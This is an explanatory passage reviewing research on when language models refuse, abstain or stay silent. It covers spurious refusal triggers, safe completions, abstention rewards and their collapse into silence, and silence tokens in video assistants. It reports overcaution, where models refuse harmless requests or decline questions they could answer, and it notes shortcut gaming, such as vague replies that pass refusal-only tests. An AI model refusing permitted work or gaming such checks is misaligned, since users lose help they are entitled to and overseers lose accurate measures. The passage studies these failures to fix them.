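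Wang and colleagues recommend putting an explicit instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. This is practical for a developer who controls the prompt, but it doesn't help when someone else uses the same model with different instructions.

A model's dependence on an instruction can also be useful if the developer plans for it. Cheng and colleagues made ten versions of their dataset, each with a different standard for what counted as known, from one correct answer in ten to ten out of ten. They added an eleventh containing only refusals. They began each question with a confidence level from 0 to 1 that matched its dataset, then fine-tuned one model on all eleven. A user could then make the model more cautious by lowering the stated level, without retraining it. Across the standards, this model was consistently a little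 more truthful than models trained separately for each one, as measured by the share of questions a model either answered correctly or rightly declined.

### Why do models refuse harmless requests?

In safety training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful replies. Whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning, so the text contains the evidence the model needs. But the model can often fit the training data by relying on individual words.

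The question "How do I kill a Python process?" asks how to stop a computer program. Suppose that "kill" appears in 100 harmful requests in the training data and two harmless ones. A model that has learned only how often refusals follow this word will give refusal a probability of 98% whenever it appears. Its total loss on these 102 decisions is about 10 nats, compared with 71 if it gave refusing and helping equal probability. Learning this association therefore removes 86% of the loss. Learning to tell what the user wants to kill is much harder and can remove only the remaining 14%.

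This problem differs from a general reluctance to answer, because the model may help with nearly every ordinary request and still refuse the programmer. Raising the threshold for refusal wouldn't fix it, because a model that relies on the word gives the programmer's question and a murderer's the same probability of refusal. The developer has to make the word less informative, for example by adding harmless requests that contain it. If "kill" appeared in 100 harmless requests as well as 100 harmful ones, it would no longer predict by itself whether a request is harmful.

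Ordinary phrases can also cue a refusal. The triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* are phrases of this kind left over from harmful requests, such as the one asking for help with a letter to a neighbour. A developer who balances the data only for alarming words such as "kill" and "bomb" may leave many of these triggers in place.

The wording of the refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a safety response into the refusal and the rationale for it. It found that stock openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues in the request, even when the openings don't contain an explicit refusal. This may be because, when every refusal starts with the same few words, the model can decide whether to refuse at the first word. The rest of the stock phrase is then easy to predict, whatever the user asked. An explanation of what is wrong with a particular request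 depends much more on the content of that request, so training on such explanations encourages the model to use what the user is asking for.

The first few words of a reply can lead a model to refuse. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) controlled the first few tokens of a base model's replies. An apologetic opening made the model refuse both unsafe requests and harmless ones, including a request about stopping a Python process. The first few words have a similar effect in machine translation, where a system that has copied the start of a source sentence almost always copies the rest.

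Even trivial differences in how the reply began had large effects. When it began with "Okay", the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests. With a blank line before "Okay", the rate was only 0.2%. The requests were the same in both cases, so the difference can't reflect a better understanding of the danger. A test that uses only one opening can therefore misrepresent how a base model handles unsafe requests.

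Safety training therefore has to change more than how often a model refuses. The model already associates certain response openings with refusal, and formulaic training examples can also teach it to associate those openings with superficial features of the request.

### Helping with the safe part

A developer can also replace the flat refusal with a safe completion, a reply that gives as much help as is safe. If a user asks for a threatening letter to a noisy neighbour, the model could instead write a firm complaint that describes the noise and proposes a meeting. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, it could decline to give instructions but explain the symptoms of exposure and when to call emergency services.

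A stock refusal fits thousands of different requests, so the model can produce it after noticing a single word. A useful partial answer has to fit the particular request, and the model can't predict most of it without working out what the user is trying to do. For example, a reply about threats makes no sense as an answer to a question about Python. Partial answers also give users with harmless purposes some help even when the model is too suspicious.

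Training examples of safe completions are harder to write than examples of refusals. A developer writing a refusal only has to decide whether the request is acceptable, while a safe completion requires someone to decide which details would be dangerous. A reply that seems harmless by itself might supply the one step a user was missing. For some requests there may be almost nothing safe to add, and a refusal with a short explanation is enough.

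A model could also learn a new shortcut, such as giving vague advice whenever a request contains an alarming word. That would effectively be a no-op, but a test that only counted refusals would record it as an improvement. Wang and colleagues' factual training had a similar side effect. On questions about a document supplied with the prompt, it raised the share of Qwen3-4B's replies that were fully accurate from 47% to 79%, but the average number of factual claims per reply fell from 8.5 to 4.2. When they rewarded the model for making more claims, its replies became longer but less accurate.

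For safe completions, a developer therefore needs to score each reply on usefulness as well as safety. If the programmer asks how to kill a Python process, a polite paragraph about using computers responsibly should score no better than a refusal.

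## Why can a reward for abstaining end in silence?

A developer who trains a model on "I don't know" examples has to decide in advance which questions it should decline. With reinforcement learning, the model can instead learn when to abstain from the scores its responses receive. A common rule gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, where the developer chooses the penalty λ. In some experiments, models trained with this rule ended up declining almost every question, including questions they would have answered correctly more than nine times out of ten.

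The rule is meant to discourage guessing. Many tests and training rewards treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model with even a 5% chance of being right does better by guessing than by admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that a test's instructions should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and that the penalty for a wrong answer should depend on that threshold. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, which is 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%.

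A model that has a probability q of answering correctly earns, on average,

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive only if q is greater than λ / (1 + λ), known as Chow's threshold after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. It is the case of Elkan's formula for the optimal threshold where an error does λ units of harm and a missed correct answer does one.

Suppose λ is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half.

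| Policy | Points per easy question | Points per hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.45 | −3.40 | −1.475 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |

Answering only the easy questions is the best policy, but abstaining on every question scores almost as well. A model that goes from always answering to always abstaining gains 1.475 of the available 1.7 points, or 87%, without having to judge which questions are easy.

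### The abstention trap

Most experiments on this rule use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The standard version also divides the difference between the reward and the average by the group's standard deviation.

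Suppose λ is 1 and a group of eight replies contains six errors and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so after the division each abstention scores 1.73 and each error −0.58. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, most of the groups that affect how often a model abstains contained only errors and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always scores above average, so the model abstains more and more before it has had a chance to find the right answers. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are zero and the model has nothing to learn from. In their runs with the smallest batch size, 64, the model quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning.

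Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help in these groups. If an abstention earned −0.9 instead of 0, the gap between it and an error would be ten times smaller, but so would the standard deviation, and the scores would still be 1.73 and −0.58. The same is true of any group with only two kinds of outcome, so the exact reward for abstaining matters only in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions. This may explain an extreme result in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which used GRPO to train agents that search for answers. Without preparatory fine-tuning, a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led to 99.9% refusal.

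Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one reply in the group is right, the question counts as solvable, and both errors and abstentions lose a point. If no reply is right, abstaining earns a point and an error loses one.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the solvability reward and the other half use a plain one, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under the plain reward, a group containing only errors and abstentions has no effect, so it can't push the model towards silence. In the second stage, all the questions use the solvability reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

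The table compares KARL with the fixed rule of +1, 0 and −1 on Natural Questions, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed rule | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed rule | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
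| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

The fixed rule did not cause complete collapse here. Qwen lost about half of its right answers but almost nine tenths of its wrong ones, so it was still more likely to decline questions it would otherwise have got wrong. With both models, KARL kept more right answers than the fixed rule on all four question sets, but it also made more mistakes. If each mistake cancels one right answer, KARL did better in seven of the eight comparisons. For Llama on Natural Questions, the fixed rule would do better if each mistake cancelled more than 1.5 right answers.

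The extra mistakes arise because a question counts as solvable if at least one of the model's eight answers is right. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt has an 83% chance of meeting that standard. When it does, abstaining loses a point, even though four out of five answers would be wrong. KARL therefore lowers the threshold for answering as well as helping the model avoid always abstaining.

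The first stage has to mix the plain reward with the other one. When Gao and colleagues used the plain reward for every question, the model stopped abstaining. It never started again in the second stage, because it no longer produced any abstentions for training to reward. Without the plain reward, the model declined 50% of the questions and got 36.0% right, close to the result of the fixed rule.

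*TIAR* (2026) also adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. The reward is +1 if all the model's attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. As under the fixed rule, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below one half, but the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining is twice as large.

### How the reward and the anchor weaken together

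In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues show that a model can fall silent even without GRPO's way of comparing replies. They treat the decision to answer as a gate controlled by a single score, v. The model answers with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

and abstains otherwise. Let m be the average number of points it earns by answering a question, which is 0.45 for the easy questions in the example and −3.4 for the hard ones. The expected reward is then P × m, and a small change in v alters it at a rate of P × (1 − P) × m.

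The factor P × (1 − P) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and it approaches zero as the model stops answering. The reward therefore has little effect on v when the model rarely answers, even for a question it should answer.

Developers usually add a KL penalty, like the one in SCoRe's first stage, as an anchor to the base model. But when Che and colleagues worked out its effect on v, they found the same factor:

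push on v = P × (1 − P) × [m − β × (v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the base model's score and β is again the strength of the penalty. As the model approaches silence, the reward and the anchor both lose their effect on it.

The anchor pulls harder inside the brackets as v falls, but far too slowly. Suppose every question has the same v, the base model answers 88% of them, and β is 0.01. In the example, m averages −1.475, so the anchor balances it only after v has fallen by 147.5, when the probability of answering is about 10⁻⁶³.

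In this analysis, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average. In the example, the model's average accuracy is 55%, well below the threshold of 82%. If λ were 1, the threshold would be 50%, always answering would earn 0.1 points per question, and the model would not collapse.
- The questions share a limited signal. If each question had its own gate, v would rise for the easy questions and fall for the hard ones. But the model has a general readiness to answer that affects all of them, and each hard question lowers it with more than seven times the force with which an easy one raises it. A signal of the model's confidence could separate the questions, but if that signal is bounded, training has to give it a very large weight first, which can take extremely long.
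- Abstaining is something the model does during training. When it abstains, it gets no information about whether its answer would have been right.

The average reward rises throughout the collapse. In the example, a model that answers 88% of questions at random earns −1.30 points per question. At 10% it earns −0.15, and at 1% about −0.015. A developer who looked only at the reward would think the model was steadily improving. The sign of trouble is that the reward approaches zero but stays negative, whereas good judgment would make it positive. The rise slows because each training step has less effect as the model becomes less likely to answer. Che and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time.

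GRPO's division by the standard deviation also makes the size of the penalty irrelevant when a model rarely answers. A group of eight will then usually contain at most one answer, and that answer scores 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the rule deducts 1 point or 4.5 for an error. This lowers the threshold for answering from an 82% chance of success to 50%. On a question with a 60% chance of success, training therefore encourages the model to answer, although the rule gives an answer −1.2 points on average.

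Some developers discard groups whose replies all earn the same reward and sample new ones, but this can't prevent the collapse because groups made up entirely of abstentions already had no effect on the model. Che and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help, because the penalty then grows without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero. The usual form of the penalty stays finite even if the model never answers.

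### Silence on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using short factual questions and a λ of 4.5. They restricted the first token of each reply to two options, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could directly measure the model's probability of answering. 80% of the training questions were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and the other 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time.

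On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002.

The model had stopped answering questions it could still answer. To check whether the training had damaged its knowledge, which might have made its silence reasonable, the researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times. Between 94% and 97% of these answers were right.

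A control experiment removed the effect of the hard questions' rewards but kept those questions' KL penalty and the same random numbers. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the model's silence on the easy ones. It doesn't show that the limited signal described in the theory was the cause, because the control also removed most of the pressure to abstain.

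At the end of the main runs, the researchers measured the gradients of the reward and the anchor on a fixed set of questions. The theory predicts that both vanish, and the reward's gradient was exactly zero while the anchor's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward's gradient was 108.

The 7-billion-parameter version of the model was more cautious from the start. When it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could have answered. It collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and by the end of training the median was 1.0, up from about 0.56 at the start. The average was only 0.65, so the model still declined many of the easy questions. The theory allows for such a late recovery, but this result comes from a single run, and most developers would have stopped training long before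 the model recovered.

The main weakness of these experiments is that Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. The results show what happens under that condition, but not how often it occurs in practice. The researchers also tested models from only one family, and they tested only single-token refusals, not refusals written in the model's own words.

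### Why doesn't the rule always cause silence?

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) used the rule of +1, 0 and −1 with GRPO and found no collapse. The paper trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. With retrieved documents in the prompt, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and the model declined 24.0% of the questions. Without them, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%, and the model declined 45.0%.

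Che and colleagues suggest that this doesn't contradict their theory. TruthRL's penalty is 1, so GRPO can't weaken it. They also think that answering everything may not have lost points in TruthRL's training data, particularly with retrieved documents.

Wei and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. They trained another version of Llama with no advantage for abstaining over making an error, and it answered almost every question. With retrieved documents, it got 60% of CRAG right and 40% wrong, so answering everything gained points. Without them, it got 43% right and 57% wrong, which would have lost 0.14 points per question. The runs without documents therefore probably met the condition for collapse, yet the model trained with the rule still answered 55% of the questions, so losing points on average makes collapse possible but doesn't guarantee it.

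Wei and colleagues say that groups containing at least one right answer discourage abstaining. If an error is penalized by 1, this is true only when right answers outnumber errors. In a group with one right answer, five errors and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5, so abstaining, which earns 0, is still better than average.

A model's accuracy can also improve during training, which makes answering more worthwhile. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not selected to cause a collapse. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 70.1% of the answers right, so always answering would break even at a penalty λ of 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34. In both runs with a penalty of about nine, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. With a penalty of about 2.9, it kept answering, although always answering would have lost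 points at the start of training.

Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race. At a penalty of 2.9, the model has to raise its accuracy to about 74% before it stops trying to answer. They tested this on logic puzzles in which the model could either make an unproven claim for a small guaranteed reward or attempt a proof for a larger one. In some runs, a program checked the proofs. In others, the model received the larger reward at random, as often as its proofs had succeeded before training, so writing better proofs did not increase its reward. They compared nine matched pairs of runs in which the guaranteed reward was initially the better choice. The model kept attempting proofs in five of the nine runs with checking and in none of the runs with random rewards.

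This suggests that letting the model improve before making the cautious choice attractive can prevent collapse. On the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only valid proofs and then switched to the less favourable rewards. The model kept giving the honest answer to at least 67% of the puzzles that tested this, whereas without the first phase that share fell to a low of 4% to 15%. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty for errors and increase it later. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test that, but KARL's two stages follow a similar order.

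For some mixes of questions, improvement during training isn't enough to prevent silence. In Che and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on most of the questions started at 15% to 35% and would have needed to reach 82%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained three models with TruthRL's method, using rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. None of the models fell silent, and changing the reward had little effect on how often they answered. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. But when Wei and colleagues tried the same rewards with retrieved documents, the share of questions the model declined rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%.

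One possible reason for the difference is that these rewards matter only in groups with all three outcomes. Retrieved documents may have produced more such groups by giving the model a chance of correctly answering questions it would otherwise always get wrong. Neither team tested this explanation.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model always answers and also reports its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when people use the model, and shows only the answers that meet it.

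Training scores the report with a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives the highest average score for reporting the true probability of being right. Che and colleagues use the Brier score:

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 20% chance of being right, reporting 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns only 0.35. The push on the report is 2 × (q − c), which doesn't contain the factor P × (1 − P). A model that reports zero confidence on a question it gets right 90% of the time therefore gets a strong push upwards, whereas a model that has stopped answering gets almost none.

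The Brier score alone can reward a model for getting worse at answering. If the model reports its confidence honestly, it scores 0.79 on average with a 30% chance of being right and 0.91 with a 10% chance, because failure is easier to predict when it is nearly certain. Che and colleagues therefore add a bonus for right answers. With their bonus of 2, the averages become 1.39 and 1.11, so the model scores higher when it is more likely to be right.

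After this training on the same mix of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of its confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22, which is still not very good, since always reporting 50% would give 0.25. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage reached 98%, accuracy 94% and the squared error 0.05.

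The researchers used a probe to read confidence from the models' internal states. They did not test whether having the models write their confidence in words would work as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same approach, in which they trained models only to answer correctly and then used a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to show. A model can make fewer mistakes just by answering fewer questions, and none by staying silent, so for each comparison with an abstention-trained model, they set the confidence threshold to make both models answer the same share of questions.

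At equal coverage, the best version of their method had an average error rate among its answers 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of that advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the difference was about five points. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average. The stronger argument for a separate threshold is that a developer can change it at any time, whereas changing TruthRL's coverage requires retraining, which may not work.

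Zhang and colleagues also examined why TruthRL did better than filtering the original model's answers. One of their filters samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The original model would have been wrong on 84.6% of the questions where this filter withheld an answer, and on 84.3% of those TruthRL declined. Learning to abstain had therefore not made TruthRL better than the filter at choosing which questions to decline, and its remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

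*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained some models with a rescaled version of the rule and fitted a separate selector to judge the original model's answers. On TriviaQA, one of the models trained with the rule answered 31.0% of the questions and got 25.7% of those wrong. The selector showed answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. This suggests that the selector separated right answers from wrong ones much better at the same coverage, although it had 2,000 training questions and the reinforcement learning had only 504.

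Grading may have made the models more cautious. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if its wording matched a reference answer. A person who reviewed 150 varied replies with help from ChatGPT found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right. When training penalises errors, each such misjudgment discourages the model from giving an answer it knows.

A separate selector can also choose badly on new kinds of question. Terven and colleagues fitted their selector only on TriviaQA and tested it on Natural Questions. It showed answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong, although the test required at least 65% confidence. Its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than the zero it would have earned by showing nothing.

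## What happens when a model must decide at every moment whether to act?

A model that answers questions decides once per question whether to abstain, but an assistant that watches live video has to decide every second whether to speak. Suppose a user points a phone at a red traffic light and asks the assistant to say when it turns green. If the light changes after 24 seconds, the assistant should choose to stay silent 24 times and speak once.

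Developers usually teach a model when to respond by using a silence token, which the model outputs when it has nothing to say. In the training data, either a silence token or a reply follows each second of video. The silence tokens are leave-it-alone examples, and models trained without them tend to answer before they have seen the evidence.

In *Beyond Answering*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this on questions that a model can answer only by waiting. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 66.5% of them too early. After Li and colleagues trained it on video with silence tokens, that share fell to 1.3%. The share it never answered rose from 17.7% to 23.9%, but the share it answered at the right time rose from 15.8% to 74.8%. The test ran the model only at three moments just after each question and three more once the answer became available, so it could have missed early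 answers in between.

The drawback is that silence tokens outnumber replies. In Li and colleagues' data, they made up about 95% to 97% of the decisions, with an average of 24 to 42 silent steps per clip, depending on the stage of training. With 24 silent steps for every reply, a model that decodes greedily needs evidence favoring a reply by more than 24 to 1 before it speaks. In *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (August 2026), which covers an assistant of this kind, Wang, Tan and colleagues write that "under uniform weights the model simply learns to stay silent".

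Developers have tried to prevent this by changing the loss, the data, the decoding or the output format.

### Changing the loss

Lu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, divide the weight of the silent turns by their number. If a training clip has N silent turns, the weights in the loss are

silent turn: 1 / N

token in a reply: 1

In a clip with 24 silent turns, the silences together then count as much as the first token of the reply, where the model decides to speak.

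To test this, Lu and colleagues trained a second model with ordinary cross-entropy, without the weights. In one of their tests, the model must speak up when a particular event happens. Accuracy on this test fell from 37.5% with the weights to 0% without them, because the unweighted model collapsed into staying silent at every step. The average over five tasks fell from 25.4% to 16.4%, and this test accounts for 7.5 of the nine points lost.

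The comparison is slightly confounded because the second model also learned from earlier replies in each clip, which Lu and colleagues normally leave out of the loss. But those replies made silence a smaller share of the training signal, so they are unlikely to have made the model stop speaking.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Video Instruction Tuning*, use focal loss, which gives less weight to decisions that the model already gets right with confidence. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each decision by

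α × (1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls as p rises. With γ = 2, a silence token that the model predicted with 99% probability keeps 0.0001 of its weight, and one it predicted with 50% probability keeps 0.25. Twenty easy silences, while the light is plainly red, then count for far less than one difficult silence, such as when a green shop sign comes into view.

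The other factor, α, balances the common and rare decisions:

α = all decisions in the batch / (number of classes × decisions in this class)

With 24 silences and one reply, α is 0.52 for each silence and 12.5 for the reply, so each class has a total weight of 12.5 before the focal factor applies.

Xia and colleagues use three classes. Besides silence and response tokens, their model can also output a standby token when a relevant event has begun but not finished. The ratio of silence to standby to response tokens in their data is about 12 to 3 to 2. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small video model, with three different losses and tested it on tasks where it has to wait for the right moment. The table gives its scores out of 100.

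| Loss | Counting repeated events | Recognising steps in a procedure | Waiting for a clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 6.5 | 21.0 | 41.7 |
| Fixed class weights | 18.6 | 41.0 | 49.2 |
| Focal loss with class weights from each batch | 27.9 | 50.7 | 82.5 |

The fixed weights were 0.3 for silence, 1.3 for standby and 2.0 for response, which already gave the three classes almost equal total weight. Overall class balance can therefore explain the first improvement but not the second, which must come from the focal factor, from recalculating the class weights for every batch, or from both. Xia and colleagues changed the two together, so their effects can't be separated. A second small model gave similar results. The scores don't show directly how often each model stayed silent, but they are consistent with ordinary cross-entropy having made the models too quiet.

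Wang, Tan and colleagues use the same formula with two classes, silence and response, and also set γ to 2. So do Li and colleagues, who average each class separately:

loss = ¼ × (mean focal loss on silences + mean focal loss on decisions to speak) + mean cross-entropy on all other tokens

Neither team reports a comparison with an unweighted loss, so the evidence for this method comes mainly from Xia and colleagues.

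Wang, Tan and colleagues isolated another cause of passivity, the token that ends the assistant's turn. This token marks the end of an exchange in an ordinary chat, but in a live stream the turn may have ended only because the user interrupted. A model trained to predict the token may therefore learn to end its replies too soon. Excluding the token from the training loss made the model speak 39% more often and its average reply 68% longer.

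*Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler correction, which weights each silence by its place in a run. The first silence has a weight of 1, each further silence 0.8, and the decision to speak 1.5. This puts more emphasis on the moments when the model has to switch between speaking and silence, and less on those when it only has to continue as before.

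Yao and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the repeated silences, and the average score was highest at 0.8. They say a weight of 1 made the model too quiet on tasks such as live commentary, but give no figures.

### Changing the data

A developer can also train on only some of the moments when the model should stay silent. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos*, trained an assistant to guide people through tasks such as cooking. In the loss, they counted every frame where the assistant should speak but only a random share of the silent frames, and they drew a new sample on each pass through the data. The model still saw the other frames as input. On average, keeping a tenth of the silent frames has the same effect as giving each of them a weight of 0.1.

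They tested the method on this guidance and on a simpler task, narrating what the person wearing the camera is doing.

| Silent frames used | Narration: precision | Narration: recall | Narration: F1 | Guidance: precision | Guidance: recall | Guidance: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.5 | 56.6 | 30.1 | 49.6 | 25.9 | 32.9 |
| 20% | 56.4 | 40.6 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 26.7 | 33.5 |
| 10% | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.7 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 34.4 |
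| 1% | 58.5 | 52.9 | 55.5 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 34.2 |

On narration, using 10% of the silent frames raised both precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues choose the threshold for speaking that gives the best F1 on separate data, so a threshold shift is unlikely to explain the gain. On guidance, recall rose while precision fell and F1 barely changed, which looks much more like a threshold shift. Deciding when a cook needs advice seems hard for reasons other than the imbalance.

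### How far should the balance move?

Some of these methods correct the imbalance much more strongly than others. The next table shows each one applied to a clip with 24 silent steps in a row and one reply. It counts only the decision to speak, not the rest of the reply, and leaves out the focal factor, which depends on the model's confidence.

| Method | Total weight of silence | Weight of the decision to speak | Ratio |
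|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 24 | 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Reduced weight for repeated silence (Yao and colleagues) | 19.4 | 1.5 | 13 to 1 |
| Fixed class weights (Xia and colleagues) | 7.2 | 2 | 3.6 to 1 |
| A tenth of silent frames (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| One over the number of silences (Lu and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Class balancing with two classes (Wang, Tan and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1 to 1 |

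With a ratio of 1 to 1, the model may often speak needlessly, because it gets a new chance to do so every second. Suppose a cue appears at 80% of the moments when the model should speak and at 20% of those when it shouldn't. If the model speaks whenever it sees the cue, it will average 0.8 correct interruptions and 4.8 needless ones per clip. Equal weights therefore suit a model that recognises the right moment very reliably, but one with weaker evidence needs some of the original bias towards silence.

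Yao and colleagues' results fit this. They think the higher weight on repeated silence helped because the model spoke at the wrong moment less often. Their question-answering test penalised a needless reply only a tenth as much as a missed one, so the scoring didn't especially favour silence.

The published scores don't fairly rank the methods, though. Wang, Tan and colleagues report 66.0% on the alerting test where Lu and colleagues scored 37.5%, but the two teams used different base models and training data. Focal loss also changes the balance during training, because it removes most of the weight from easy silences but not from difficult ones.

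### Changing the decoding or the output format

An older remedy changes decoding rather than training. Yu and Chai (2025) explain in *Temporally-Grounded Language Generation* that the developers of VideoLLM-online, a 2024 model, noticed it was biased towards silence, so they let it stay silent only if the silence token's probability was above a threshold, which is 0.725 by default. Yu and Chai raised the threshold to 0.8 for one of their tests because the model spoke too little.

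A threshold is easy to change, but the best value depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found a clear trade-off between precision and recall on both of their tasks, narration and guidance. They also asked people which setting they preferred. Choosing the setting with the highest F1 matched people's preference 80% of the time for narration and 67% for guidance, more often than choosing by precision or recall alone.

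Yu and Chai's own model is trained without silence labels. It learns to predict a token that marks the start of speech, and the loss covers only the text. When people use the model, it makes a prediction after each frame. If it predicts anything other than the start token, the system discards the prediction and waits for the next frame.

This model scored higher than VideoLLM-online on a metric that combines the content and timing of a model's output, with 38.3 against 26.5 on football commentary and 17.8 against 9.2 on instructions for practical tasks. But unlike VideoLLM-online, it can keep processing video while it generates text, so the missing silence labels may not be the reason for its higher scores.

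The test also provides little evidence about restraint, because it covers only short stretches in which a human commentator or instructor was speaking. The loss covers only text, so it doesn't directly discourage the model from starting to speak when the human stayed quiet. A model trained this way may be able to take the opposite shortcut and talk all the time.

Current assistants still make both kinds of mistake. Li and colleagues' model scored 12.8% on tasks that require a model to speak when an event occurs and stay silent until then, while people scored 91.5%. The model was also trained to start conversations unprompted, and it did so in 24 of 25 test videos, typically 3.5 times a minute. Another model rated 93 of its 173 messages as good. A video in which the model said nothing scored zero, the same as a bad message, so the model got no credit for recognising that nothing was worth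 saying.

### Tool calls, robots and cars

An agent with tools also has to decide at each step whether to use them. If every training example that lists tools also calls one, the list becomes a surface cue for calling one, and the model may search the web for something it can already see. To prevent this, Li and colleagues add descriptions of one to four random tools to half of the examples that involve no tool call, without changing the correct response.

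Examples of tool use make up 5.3% of their data, and examples that combine several skills make up another 4.5%. Only about 10% to 18% of the examples that list tools would use one, depending on how many of the combined examples include a call. A model could fit such data by becoming unlikely to call tools in any situation.

It isn't clear whether this happened. Access to tools raised the model's accuracy on 167 questions about videos from 35.9% to 48.5%, so the model still made some useful calls. It used tools on 41% of the questions, but Li and colleagues don't report how many questions needed one, or how a model trained without the added tool descriptions would have done. To find out, a developer would have to train both versions and count the needed and needless calls each one makes. Testing only on questions that need no tool wouldn't settle this, because a model that never calls a tool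 would make no needless calls. Dong and colleagues found with two small models that accuracy can also hide the problem.

There is better evidence on a related skill, drawing a box around an object the user names. Li and colleagues' training data included requests for objects that were not in the picture, for which the right response is to draw no box. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B drew boxes for 26 of 37 objects that were present and for none of 13 that were absent. After training, it drew boxes for all 37 and for two of the 13. The test is small, but the no-box examples didn't make the model passive, probably because it also learned from many examples of objects that were present.

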